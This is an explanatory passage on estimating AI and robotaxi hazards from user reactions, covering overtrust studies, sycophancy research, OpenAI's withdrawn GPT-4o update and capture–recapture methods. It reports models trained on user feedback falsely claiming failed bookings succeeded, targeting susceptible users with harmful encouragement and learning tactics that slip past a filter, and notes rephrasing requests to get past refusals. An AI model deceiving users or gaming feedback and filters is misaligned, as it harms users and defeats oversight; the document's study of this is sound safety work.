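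Rephrasing can be a workaround too. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to break into someone's email account, the user may say that the question is for a novel and get an answer. The rule that Alexa's researchers used would treat these two requests as a pair to learn from, because an unsuccessful request was followed by a successful one. That makes sense when someone wants to hear a song, but here the chatbot should have refused both times. If the developer taught it to answer the first version of the question, people would rephrase less, and the owner of the email account would be in more danger.

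## What if people trust the system, or it learns to please them?

People who trust a system react to fewer of its errors, so reactions can become rarer while the system becomes more dangerous. Suppose an update doubles a system's hazard rate h from 2% to 4%, while growing trust cuts the detection rate s from 80% to 30%. In every 10,000 encounters, reactions to real hazards fall from 160 to 120, and hazards that draw no reaction rise from 40 to 280.

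A system that pleases people can distort the measure further. Users of a flattering chatbot may prefer its harmful answers to its harmless ones, and a company that trains the chatbot on their ratings may then cause it to give more harmful answers.

### Following a robot that had already failed

The best-known experiment on deference to robots is a mock fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology, described in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). Each of the 26 participants met a guide robot minutes before the alarm went off, and the robot guided half of them badly in that time.

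Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a 2016 press release, describes the experiment. A hidden researcher steered a robot that led each volunteer to a conference room. In some runs, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. While the volunteer filled in a survey behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was lit up and pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit the volunteer had come in through.

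All 26 people followed the robot. If we count leaving by the familiar exit as the defensive reaction, nobody reacted defensively, including the 13 who had seen the robot fail. With only 13 people, though, the true share who would follow a robot they had seen fail could be as low as about 75%.

Following the robot wasn't clearly a mistake, either. There was smoke in the hallway they had come through, and a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" might have been leading them to a safer exit. Smaller follow-up tests are better evidence of misplaced trust. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. But there were only 42 volunteers altogether, mostly college students, according to the release, which leaves about 16 for all the follow-ups.

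A larger experiment, with 112 people, also found that people follow guide robots. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning, and 95% of participants followed a robot to a more distant, less familiar exit. The experiment compared individuals with groups and two approaches to robot design, so it is better evidence of trust in guide robots generally than of trust in one that has just failed.

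People were much less forgiving in an online experiment. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked participants to find their way out of virtual mazes, with or without a robot guide. When the robot performed poorly in the first round, self-reported trust fell by 53%, and people who no longer trusted it mostly chose not to use it in the second. These participants were in no physical danger, and they decided whether to use the robot before the round began.

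The Georgia Tech researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of the mock fire. *The Development of Overtrust* adds that people in danger may shift responsibility onto the robot. If either explanation is right, tests in calm conditions will overestimate how readily people object in an emergency. Live evacuations are hard to stage, and *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes work on a virtual alternative. But if people defer to the robot only when they feel in real danger, a headset may not reproduce that deference.

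### Three reasons for silence

People may fail to react to an error because they don't notice it, because they notice it but defer to the system, or because they have no way to object. The detection rate is the product of three shares:

s = share who notice × share of those willing to object × share of those able to

Suppose a system makes 100 errors. People miss 40 of them, defer to the system on 30, and want to object to another 10 but can't. They react to the remaining 20, so s is 20%. A new complaint button could help with only 10 of the 80 silent cases.

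The maze researchers saw the first cause in pilot tests. One robot searched everywhere except near the exit, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes before they realised it had failed. Another kept colliding with a wall, and participants didn't understand anything was wrong. The researchers dropped these failures from the main experiments, partly because the sessions took too long. The 53% fall in trust therefore comes from failures that people could recognise, and hidden failures would presumably have reduced trust less.

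The second cause is that people defer to the system. *The Development of Overtrust* reports that people in the mock fire followed the robot even when they noticed it was going the wrong way. The Allegheny County screeners who caught wrong risk scores could check family records and were not facing an emergency.

The third cause is common when the harm falls on someone outside the interaction. If a man asks a chatbot whether his girlfriend is manipulative and it answers yes, she can't give feedback on the answer and may never learn about the conversation. The user's reaction may go unrecorded too, since someone who regrets sending a message that a chatbot wrote has little reason to go back and report that.

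Interviews can help separate the first two causes. A researcher could show people the error afterwards and ask whether they noticed it at the time. But people may be embarrassed to admit that they followed a machine they knew was wrong.

### Harmful conversations with good ratings

Users sometimes praise conversations that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values.

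Claude models classified the conversations. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step on a four-step scale, which is a fairly loose standard. Severe cases were rare, according to Anthropic's summary:

| What the conversation could distort | Share of conversations with severe potential |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
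| Actions | 1 in 6,000 |

In some of the severe cases, Claude assured users that they really were under surveillance or really were divine. In others, it wrote messages to partners or relatives that users appeared to send word for word. Anthropic notes that users usually asked for this kind of help and seldom questioned it.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than average, for all three types of distortion. The pattern held across subject areas, so it can't just be that people rate relationship advice more generously than help with code.

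The ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, but stayed above average when there were signs that users had adopted false beliefs.

Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers recognised harm. They counted remarks such as "it wasn't me" as signs of a regretted action, and people who write that are unlikely to be pleased. They also counted grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs of a false belief. Still, someone who believes a false story would plausibly keep thanking the chatbot for it.

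A conversation can have the potential for harm without causing any. Someone who asks for a break-up message and likes the result may have got the help she needed. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to the AI. They also couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Researchers would have to follow people after the conversation to learn how many ended up worse off.

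The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may not mean that Claude became more hazardous. If newer models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer reasons to submit ratings about such mistakes. Conversations with moderate or severe potential would then make up a larger share of the rated sample, even if they were no more common among all conversations.

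### Experiments with flattering advice

An experiment can give similar people different answers, which avoids some of these problems. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too much.

The study first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. When given statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of the answers that took a clear position.

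The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to do one or the other. This table shows how much higher or lower the flattered group scored, in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

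| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for more | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The flattering advice made people less willing to apologise or make amends, yet they rated it more highly. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

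There was no neutral group, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the criticism making people more apologetic and less satisfied. In the live chats, nobody independently established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident. In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong, but the effects, which were larger than in the live chats, may not carry over to real life.

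In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but the flattery influenced them just as much. So a survey showing that people distrust chatbots would be poor evidence that they resist chatbots' bad advice.

### When more hazard brings fewer complaints

The reaction rate rises with hazard only if people react more often to harmful behavior than to harmless behavior (s > f). If they react less often, the rate falls as hazard increases. Suppose users press thumbs down after 20% of harmless answers but only 12% of harmful ones, because the harmful ones flatter them. If the share of harmful answers triples from 5% to 15%, the thumbs-down rate falls from 19.6% to 18.8%, which would look to the developer like a small improvement.

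This reversal is most likely when an answer pleases the user now but does harm later or to someone else. It could also help explain why praise tended to follow requests that were slightly more toxic in the chatbot conversations that Liu and colleagues studied. The reversal is less likely when a chatbot gives the wrong time for a train, because the user soon finds out and has reason to complain.

Most chatbots make both kinds of error, so a single complaint rate is hard to interpret. A new version that gets more facts right and flatters more would get fewer complaints for both reasons, but only the first is an improvement. A developer could ask users for a second rating a week later, when some of the harm has become visible. That might reveal messages the user regrets, but it probably wouldn't reveal false beliefs that the user still holds.

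### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

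OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The thumbs data probably amplified the problem, but OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish a measurement of how much each change contributed.

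OpenAI's standard tests looked good before the launch, and the small share of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test specifically for sycophancy. The company went ahead because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

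Thumbs ratings were thus part of both the training and the test. OpenAI lists them among the measures in its A/B tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If training teaches a model to win thumbs up through flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that counts thumbs up. Adding more users to the test would have made the result more precise without correcting this error.

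OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

### Models trained on simulated users

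Several months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown a more extreme version of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used one language model to simulate users and rate the answers of other, small language models. They then trained the small models to produce more of what the simulated users liked, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

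In one test, a model had to book travel with a tool that always failed. Simulated users couldn't see what the tool had done, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Real customers would eventually discover that they had no booking, but by then they would already have given their rating.

In another test, users talked to the model as if to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

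Such selective behaviour is hard to detect from averages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone initially gives a thumbs down to 10% of answers, and that the model's encouragement lowers this to 2% for the susceptible users, who make up 2% of all users. The overall rate falls only from 10% to 9.84%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed little or no change in the trained models, probably because the test questions didn't resemble the conversations that triggered the harmful behaviour.

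The researchers tried to prevent the problem by mixing safety examples into the training data, but this didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the data. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which reduced bad behaviour in some settings. In the booking test, the filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model being trained learned instead to talk people out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

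The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers. It doesn't measure how many real users would, because the researchers designed the simulated users to respond in exploitable ways. They also describe one of the four settings as unrealistic. The main model was small and is now old, though larger models with up to 27 billion parameters showed similar problems.

Later evidence suggests that the choice of training signal matters a great deal. The GPT-4o update is partly consistent with the simulations. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users probably helped make the model more flattering, but OpenAI did not report that it singled out susceptible users.

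Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Such models predict which answers people would prefer and help guide training. The researchers generated 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and had the preference model choose among them. Its choices were about as likely to be disempowering as the answers in general. So a broader signal like this seems to avoid most of the push towards pleasing users, but it doesn't make disempowering answers less likely. The test used artificial prompts, and the model that judged the answers was inconsistent.

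### Three ways to lower a count

A developer can reduce reactions by removing the hazard, by soothing people, or by making it harder to react. The count alone can't distinguish these. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. Users object to 30% of the harmful ones and 0.2% of the harmless ones. Three different changes then have almost the same effect on the number of objections:

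| Change | Harmful conversations | Objections | Harmful conversations without an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 498 | 700 |
| The developer removes half of the hazard | 500 | 349 | 350 |
| A soothing tone halves the detection rate | 1,000 | 348 | 850 |
| A longer complaint form makes 30% of objectors give up | 1,000 | 349 | 790 |

A manager with a target of 30% fewer complaints would meet it in all three cases. Lengthening the form is probably the easiest way, and a company might do it without any bad intent, because it wants more detailed complaints. A training algorithm that rewards the absence of complaints likewise reinforces whatever reduces them, which may be flattery or concealment.

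Reassuring people is sometimes right. If a harmless noise in a robotaxi frightens passengers, explaining it lowers the false-alarm rate f without hiding any danger. Reassurance becomes a problem when it also hides real faults, as when a chatbot says that a failed booking has gone through.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Reaction counts are especially vulnerable to this because the system itself often talks to the people whose reactions we count. A robotaxi can do little to change how a van driver feels about being cut off, but a chatbot can apologise, flatter or persuade before the user presses the button.

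### Keeping complaints out of training

Negative reactions can still be useful if a company keeps them out of training and has someone independent review them. OpenAI observes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. It also lists user feedback among the signals it monitored in the two days before it decided to withdraw the GPT-4o update, although it doesn't say which signals were decisive. The same users' approval had been misleading before the launch, so a company should treat complaints as a reason to look for faults but keep looking even when users praise the system.

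The company would have to keep this type of user rating out of training altogether, rather than set aside some users' ratings and train on the rest. If a model learns from a million people that flattery earns good ratings, it will also flatter the users whose ratings were set aside, and their ratings will rise too. The company should also avoid choosing between versions on ratings alone, because picking the best-liked of ten candidates also favours flattery, though less than training does.

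Reviewers should read a random sample of all conversations, including those that users praised or didn't rate. If 2% of conversations are harmful, a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of containing none, while a sample of 300 has less than a 1% chance. Reviewers also need to see what the system did. In the booking test, a conversation in which the model claimed success would look fine to anyone who couldn't see the record showing that the tool had failed.

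The reviewers' verdicts need the same protection as the complaints. When Williams and colleagues used a model to filter the training data, the booking model learned a subtler tactic that got past the filter. It is harder for a model to learn to get past a reviewer whose judgements are never used in training, though the reviewer can still miss subtle manipulation.

This approach has a drawback, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that users' explanations help models correct their mistakes. As a compromise, engineers could use complaints to find and fix particular faults, then check each fix with a test that doesn't depend on whether users are pleased. For the booking assistant, they could compare what it told customers with the airline's records.

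Reviewers also need the authority to delay a release. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong with the GPT-4o update, but the company gave more weight to the users who liked it. OpenAI now says it will block a launch based on such judgements even when the A/B tests look good.

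## How can reaction counts be turned into an estimate of hazard?

An analyst can estimate hazard from a reaction count if she knows how often people react to real hazards (s) and how often they react to harmless behaviour (f). The algebra is simple, but s and f are much harder to measure because they vary between places, people and months. When hazards are rare, even a small error in f can greatly change the estimate.

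### Correcting the count

The reaction-rate equation is r = h·s + (1 − h)·f. Solving it for the hazard rate gives

h = (r − f) / (s − f)

Subtracting f removes the false alarms, and dividing by s − f corrects for the hazards that people missed. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) introduced for a similar problem. The share of people who test positive for a disease is a bad estimate of the share who have it, because the test misses some ill people and wrongly flags some healthy ones.

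For System A in the first section, r is 2.58%, s is 80% and f is 1%, so h is 1.58/79, or 2%. The estimate changes if the analyst has the wrong value for s or f:

| Assumed s | Assumed f | Estimated hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 2.0% |
| 60% | 1% | 2.7% |
| 80% | 0% | 3.2% |
| 80% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 80% | 3% | −0.5% |

An error of 20 percentage points in s raises the estimate by about a third. An error of one point in f, in either direction, changes it by more than that. The negative estimate in the last row is impossible. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues point out in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such a result means the assumed rates don't fit the data, perhaps because they come from a different population.

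The formula fails when s equals f, as it did for the doctors who dismissed every drug alert, but it still works when s is below f. Users of the flattering chatbot in the previous section pressed thumbs down after 20% of harmless answers and 12% of harmful ones. If the overall rate is 18.8%, the formula correctly gives (18.8 − 20)/(12 − 20), or 15% harmful answers. However, the developer would need to know both rates, and would then already have found the problem.

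### Rare hazards and false alarms

Suppose s and f are the same as for System A, and only one encounter in 10,000 is hazardous. In 10,000 encounters, we would expect about 100 false alarms and 0.8 reactions to a real hazard. If f were 1.1% instead of 1%, we would expect about 10 more false alarms, and this increase alone would be over twelve times the expected number of reactions to a real hazard.

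Edwards and colleagues give an example from HIV testing. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from f, which researchers had estimated from only 32 people known not to have HIV, one of whom tested positive.

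The same thing would happen with System A. If an analyst knew r and s exactly and measured f on 1,000 harmless encounters, her estimate of h would still have a margin of about 0.8 points either way. She would need about 10,000 harmless encounters to cut the margin to 0.2 points. Measuring s on 100 hazardous encounters is enough for a margin of 0.2 points.

Differences between places add more uncertainty. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, 1.5% of a sample of people in Santa Clara County, California, tested positive. The researchers gave a 95% interval of 0.7% to 1.8% for the infection rate. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) widened this to 0.3% to 2.4%, mainly because the test's accuracy might vary between laboratories. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, recommend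 including such variation in the estimate. People's reactions to robotaxis probably vary more between cities than a test's accuracy varies between laboratories.

Counting only strong reactions misses more hazards, but it can greatly reduce the number of encounters needed to detect a change. Suppose an analyst wants an 80% chance of noticing that a hazard has doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000 encounters. If people react in 80% of hazardous encounters and 1% of harmless ones, she needs about 25 million encounters both before and after the change. If she counts only emergency braking, those rates might drop to 50% and 0.01%, and she would need about 1.1 million encounters in each period.

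### Reviewing encounters where nobody reacted

The most direct way to measure s and f is to have experts review recorded encounters, including a random sample of those in which nobody reacted. If experts reviewed only the reactions, they would find that 62% were justified for System A and 61% for System B, and they would not see that people miss far more of System B's hazards.

The difference appears once the experts also look at 1,000 encounters without a reaction:

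| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Justified reactions | 160 of 258 | 150 of 245 |
| Hazards in 1,000 encounters without a reaction | about 4 | about 36 |
| Estimated hazards without a reaction, in all 10,000 encounters | about 40 | about 350 |
| Detection rate s | 80% | 30% |
| Hazard rate h | 2% | 5% |

The review measures h directly, but reactions make it more efficient. Four hazards is a small number, so allowing for chance, the estimate for System A could be anywhere from 1.7% to 2.6%. If the experts had reviewed 1,258 encounters chosen at random, the range would have been about 1.3% to 2.9%. The reaction count can also serve as a warning between reviews, as long as s and f stay the same.

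Reviewers have to judge whether someone would have come to harm if nobody had adjusted. A dramatic swerve could persuade them there was a hazard, so they should first see only the positions and speeds up to the moment of the reaction. Two reviewers should judge each case separately. If they often disagree, the estimate of h is uncertain by more than its sampling error.

A count of zero cannot be scaled up to correct for missed problems. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The chatbot's automated quality check flagged none of 100 test conversations, although human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The check responded only when the chatbot crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule, so it could not detect ordinary mistakes, however many there were. In a larger set of 220 conversations,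 an AI judge had written notes about possible bugs in 125, but the check did not use them. For the same reason, a company that receives no complaints should find out whether its complaint form works.

### Planting errors

Experts can also measure s by planting known errors and counting how many of them people catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes two precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the X-ray images that airport screeners watch. Clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results are known to the regulator but not to the staff.

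*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends planting errors in work that experts have already checked, and mixing that work with error-free work. Without the error-free work, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. An analyst should also measure the detection rate s and the false-alarm rate f on the same people at the same time, because both rise when people object more readily. In the paper's calculations, reviewers who catch 50% of errors with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 79% with a 20% false-alarm rate, even if their skill stayed the same.

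Planted errors measure detection only for the types of error that someone thought to plant. People who suspect a test may also be more careful than usual, which Pistillo and colleagues say probably makes detection look better than it is.

Whether planting is ethical depends on who bears the risk. A company can put a security flaw in an isolated copy of its code and delete the copy after the test, but nobody should make a robotaxi pull out in front of a van to see whether the driver brakes. A simulator is a safer way to estimate s for road hazards, though people may react differently there. The hidden-driver experiments described earlier can help estimate f, as long as the driving is safe.

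### Borrowed rates

It is tempting to measure s and f once and use them everywhere. For the three systems in the first section, this would defeat the purpose of the correction:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hazard | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| Estimate using each system's own s and f | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| Estimate using System A's s and f for all | 2.0% | 1.8% | 6.0% |

With borrowed rates, the order is as wrong as it was for the uncorrected counts, and System C looks even worse than before.

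Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. AI judges marked two models' answers to exam questions, and Fiedler corrected the marks for the judges' errors. On biology questions, one judge's s − f was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using a single set of rates for both models could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion that the more accurate model was worse. The error grows in proportion to 1/(s − f), so it is largest when people, or AI judges, can barely tell good behaviour from bad.

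Detection rates can also fall as people lose practice. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of doctors whose hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas, a type of bowel growth, in 28.4% of procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after it. Different patients or less effort could explain part of the fall. But if AI tools weaken the skills people need to notice errors, a value of s measured at launch will be too high a year later, and the hazard estimate will be too low.

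An analyst should therefore estimate s and f separately for each city, for new and experienced users, and for each period. Small groups give noisy estimates, so she may have to combine some of them, but she should first check that their rates are similar.

### Estimating the incidents nobody reported

Complaints miss most problems, as the drug safety studies showed, but two incomplete lists can help estimate the total. Suppose bus drivers log 60 blocked roads in a month, emergency calls report 40, and 12 incidents appear in both lists. The bus drivers therefore logged 12 of the 40 incidents in the calls, or 30%. If they also logged 30% of all incidents, the total is

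60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists contain 88 distinct incidents, so the estimate implies that 112 went unreported. Because only 12 incidents appear on both lists, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 120 to 270.

This method is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. In the 1890s, the Danish biologist Petersen used it to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord.

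Estimating a total from the overlap between two lists has worked well in at least one test on accident records. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) compared registers of deaths at work in Norway from 2000 to 2003. The Labour Inspection Authority had recorded 171 deaths and the national mortality register 141, with 98 in both. Together they held 214 distinct deaths, and the overlap gave an estimated total of 246. Two other registers then revealed 32 more deaths, which brought the count to 246. The match is partly luck, since a different pair of registers gave an estimate of 265, and all four may have missed some deaths.

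The calculation assumes that appearing in one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. That is doubtful for blocked roads, because a car that stops on a main street at rush hour attracts bus drivers and callers alike. Here is a city with 440 incidents that would produce the same two lists:

| | Conspicuous incidents | Obscure incidents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 40 | 400 | 440 |
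| Logged by bus drivers | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Reported in emergency calls | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| In both lists | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Capture–recapture estimate | 40 | 400 | 200 |

The estimate is right for each type of incident separately, but when the analyst combines the types, it is less than half the true number. Separating them helps if the records show each incident's type, although an overlap of two incidents is too small to rely on. In practice, some incidents will happen where neither bus drivers nor callers could see them, and no calculation from these lists can estimate how many.

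Links between the channels can also make the estimate too low. *Estimation of the burden of out-of-hospital traumatic cardiac arrest in Karachi, Pakistan* compared hospital and ambulance records, but ambulances took most of their patients to those same hospitals, so its estimate may be too low. But if bus drivers don't log a blocked road once someone has called the police, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. Poor matching also raises the estimate. Missing 3 of the 12 shared incidents would raise it from 200 to 267.

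When analysts can't measure the dependence, they can still report a range. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) does this for the number of people who inject drugs in Brussels, assuming only upper and lower limits on the dependence. For the blocked roads, suppose the odds that callers report an incident are between one and three times as high if bus drivers also logged it. The total is then between 200 and 424, before allowing for chance.

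A better solution is to choose the second list at random. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, did this to count breast cancer recurrences around Atlanta. They already had a list of reported recurrences. For the second, they drew 200 patients at random and had specialists check their medical records. A random draw doesn't favour conspicuous cases, and the checks also show how many of the original reports were wrong. The review of encounters with and without reactions works the same way.

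### When fewer reactions mean more harm

Even a well-measured reaction count can mislead someone who uses it to judge a change to the system. Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge a drug by a quick measure, such as blood pressure, instead of waiting to see who has a heart attack. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict standard for these surrogate measures, under which a test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether it affects the outcome that matters.

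*Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets out Prentice's approach as four criteria. For a software update, with reactions as the surrogate and harm as the outcome, they are:

1. The update affects harm.
2. The update affects reactions.
3. Harm depends on reactions.
4. Among cases with the same reactions, harm is equally likely with or without the update.

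The fourth is the most demanding, because it requires that the update have no effect on harm that doesn't show up in reactions. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard, but it is still worth asking whether a proposed measure meets it.

Prentice stresses that whether a surrogate is valid depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a valid surrogate for heart disease when comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but not two that lower cholesterol. Similarly, swerves might be a fair way to compare two settings for how a robotaxi merges, but they would be a poor way to judge an update that also makes the car look friendlier, since people might then keep less distance from it.

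Reactions prevent some of the harm they are used to predict. Braking makes a crash less likely in a single hazardous encounter, but streets with more braking may still have more crashes. An analyst should therefore test the relationship between reactions and harm across streets or weeks rather than across individual encounters.

The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate but makes the outcome worse, even though a better surrogate usually goes with a better outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug that regulators approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats, and people with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems. Later trials found that the drug increased these deaths.

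A coding agent could produce the same paradox. Suppose projects with more objections from developers have also tended to have more security flaws, so a company uses objections as its measure of hazard. It then releases an update that halves the number of visible bugs but doubles the number of hidden flaws. With invented numbers for 1,000 tasks:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
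| Visible bugs, costing 1 hour each | 400 | 200 |
| Hidden security flaws, costing 200 hours each | 5 | 10 |
| Objections (to 90% of visible bugs) | 360 | 180 |
| Total cost | 1,400 hours | 2,200 hours |

Objections fall by half even though the cost rises by more than half. The company wouldn't discover this problem by measuring s for visible bugs. It would have to measure s separately for security flaws, where s is zero, and look for those flaws in a way that doesn't rely on objections.

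### A monitoring study for a robotaxi fleet

Suppose a city wants to know whether a software update makes robotaxis more hazardous. The operator installs the update on 100 of its 200 cars, chosen at random, for four weeks. All 200 drive the same streets in the same weather.

The comparison between updated and other cars solves much of the problem with false alarms. Bystanders can't tell which version a car is running, so s and f should be the same for both groups. The difference in reaction rates is then

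difference in r = (s − f) × difference in h

The false alarms cancel out, apart from the small effect of f on s − f. If people react in 3.10% of encounters with updated cars and 2.58% of encounters with the others, and s − f is 79 percentage points, the update has raised the hazard by about 0.66 percentage points. If the old hazard was 2%, that is an increase of a third. A comparison with human drivers at the same junctions would also be useful but would need separate values of s and f.

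The next step is to measure exposure. The city could count an encounter whenever a robotaxi and another road user would reach the same spot within three seconds of each other if neither adjusted. Software should identify encounters from positions and speeds, whether or not anyone reacts. The cars' own sensors can supply the data, but roadside lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, would give the city an independent check. Salah and colleagues note that lidar covers a radius of up to about 100 metres and records shapes instead of faces and number plates. It works less well in heavy rain, fog and snow. The software can also lose track of people who pass behind a van, or confuse two people, so someone should compare a sample of its tracks with what happened.

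The main reaction to count would be hard braking or a sharp swerve by the other road user after the robotaxi started the conflict. Complaints, emergency calls and bus drivers' logs would go in separate lists, with times and locations so that analysts can match them. The city should also count cyclists and pedestrians on each street before and after robotaxis arrive. Comparing the two groups of cars can't reveal people who have started to avoid the street, because they avoid both groups.

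Reviewers would then examine encounters from both groups of cars, some with reactions and some without, without knowing which version was driving. If hazards are very rare, 1,000 random encounters may contain none, so the reviewers could draw more of their sample from encounters that left little room to avoid a collision, and give those cases less weight to compensate. The reviewers should work for the city or a university, and the operator shouldn't use their verdicts to train the software during the study.

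The city should write down its decision rule before the study starts. For example:

- If an updated car initiates a conflict that seriously injures someone, the operator pauses the update immediately.
- If the 95% interval for the difference in hazard lies entirely above zero, the operator withdraws the update.
- If the interval rules out an increase of 0.2 points or more, and the reviewers find no drop in s, the operator may install the update on the other cars.
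- In any other case, the study continues to a second date that the city has already chosen.

The city fixes the study's dates so that nobody can extend it until the results look better, just as a developer can't extend a failed test drive to improve its average. If the update changes nothing, ruling out an increase of 0.2 points would take about 160,000 encounters per group, or 57 per car per day, which is plausible in a busy city. The true requirement would be higher because encounters at the same junction tend to be similar. The study would still take weeks rather than years. It would only measure hazard, so forecasting crashes would also require a crash-to-conflict ratio or an extreme value model, with the problems described earlier.

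For delivery robots, a city could count the pedestrians who stop abruptly or step off the kerb when a robot comes within two metres. Some people make way out of ordinary courtesy, so the city could compare this with the same count for a person pushing a trolley of about the same size and speed.

### Has anyone done this for an AI system?

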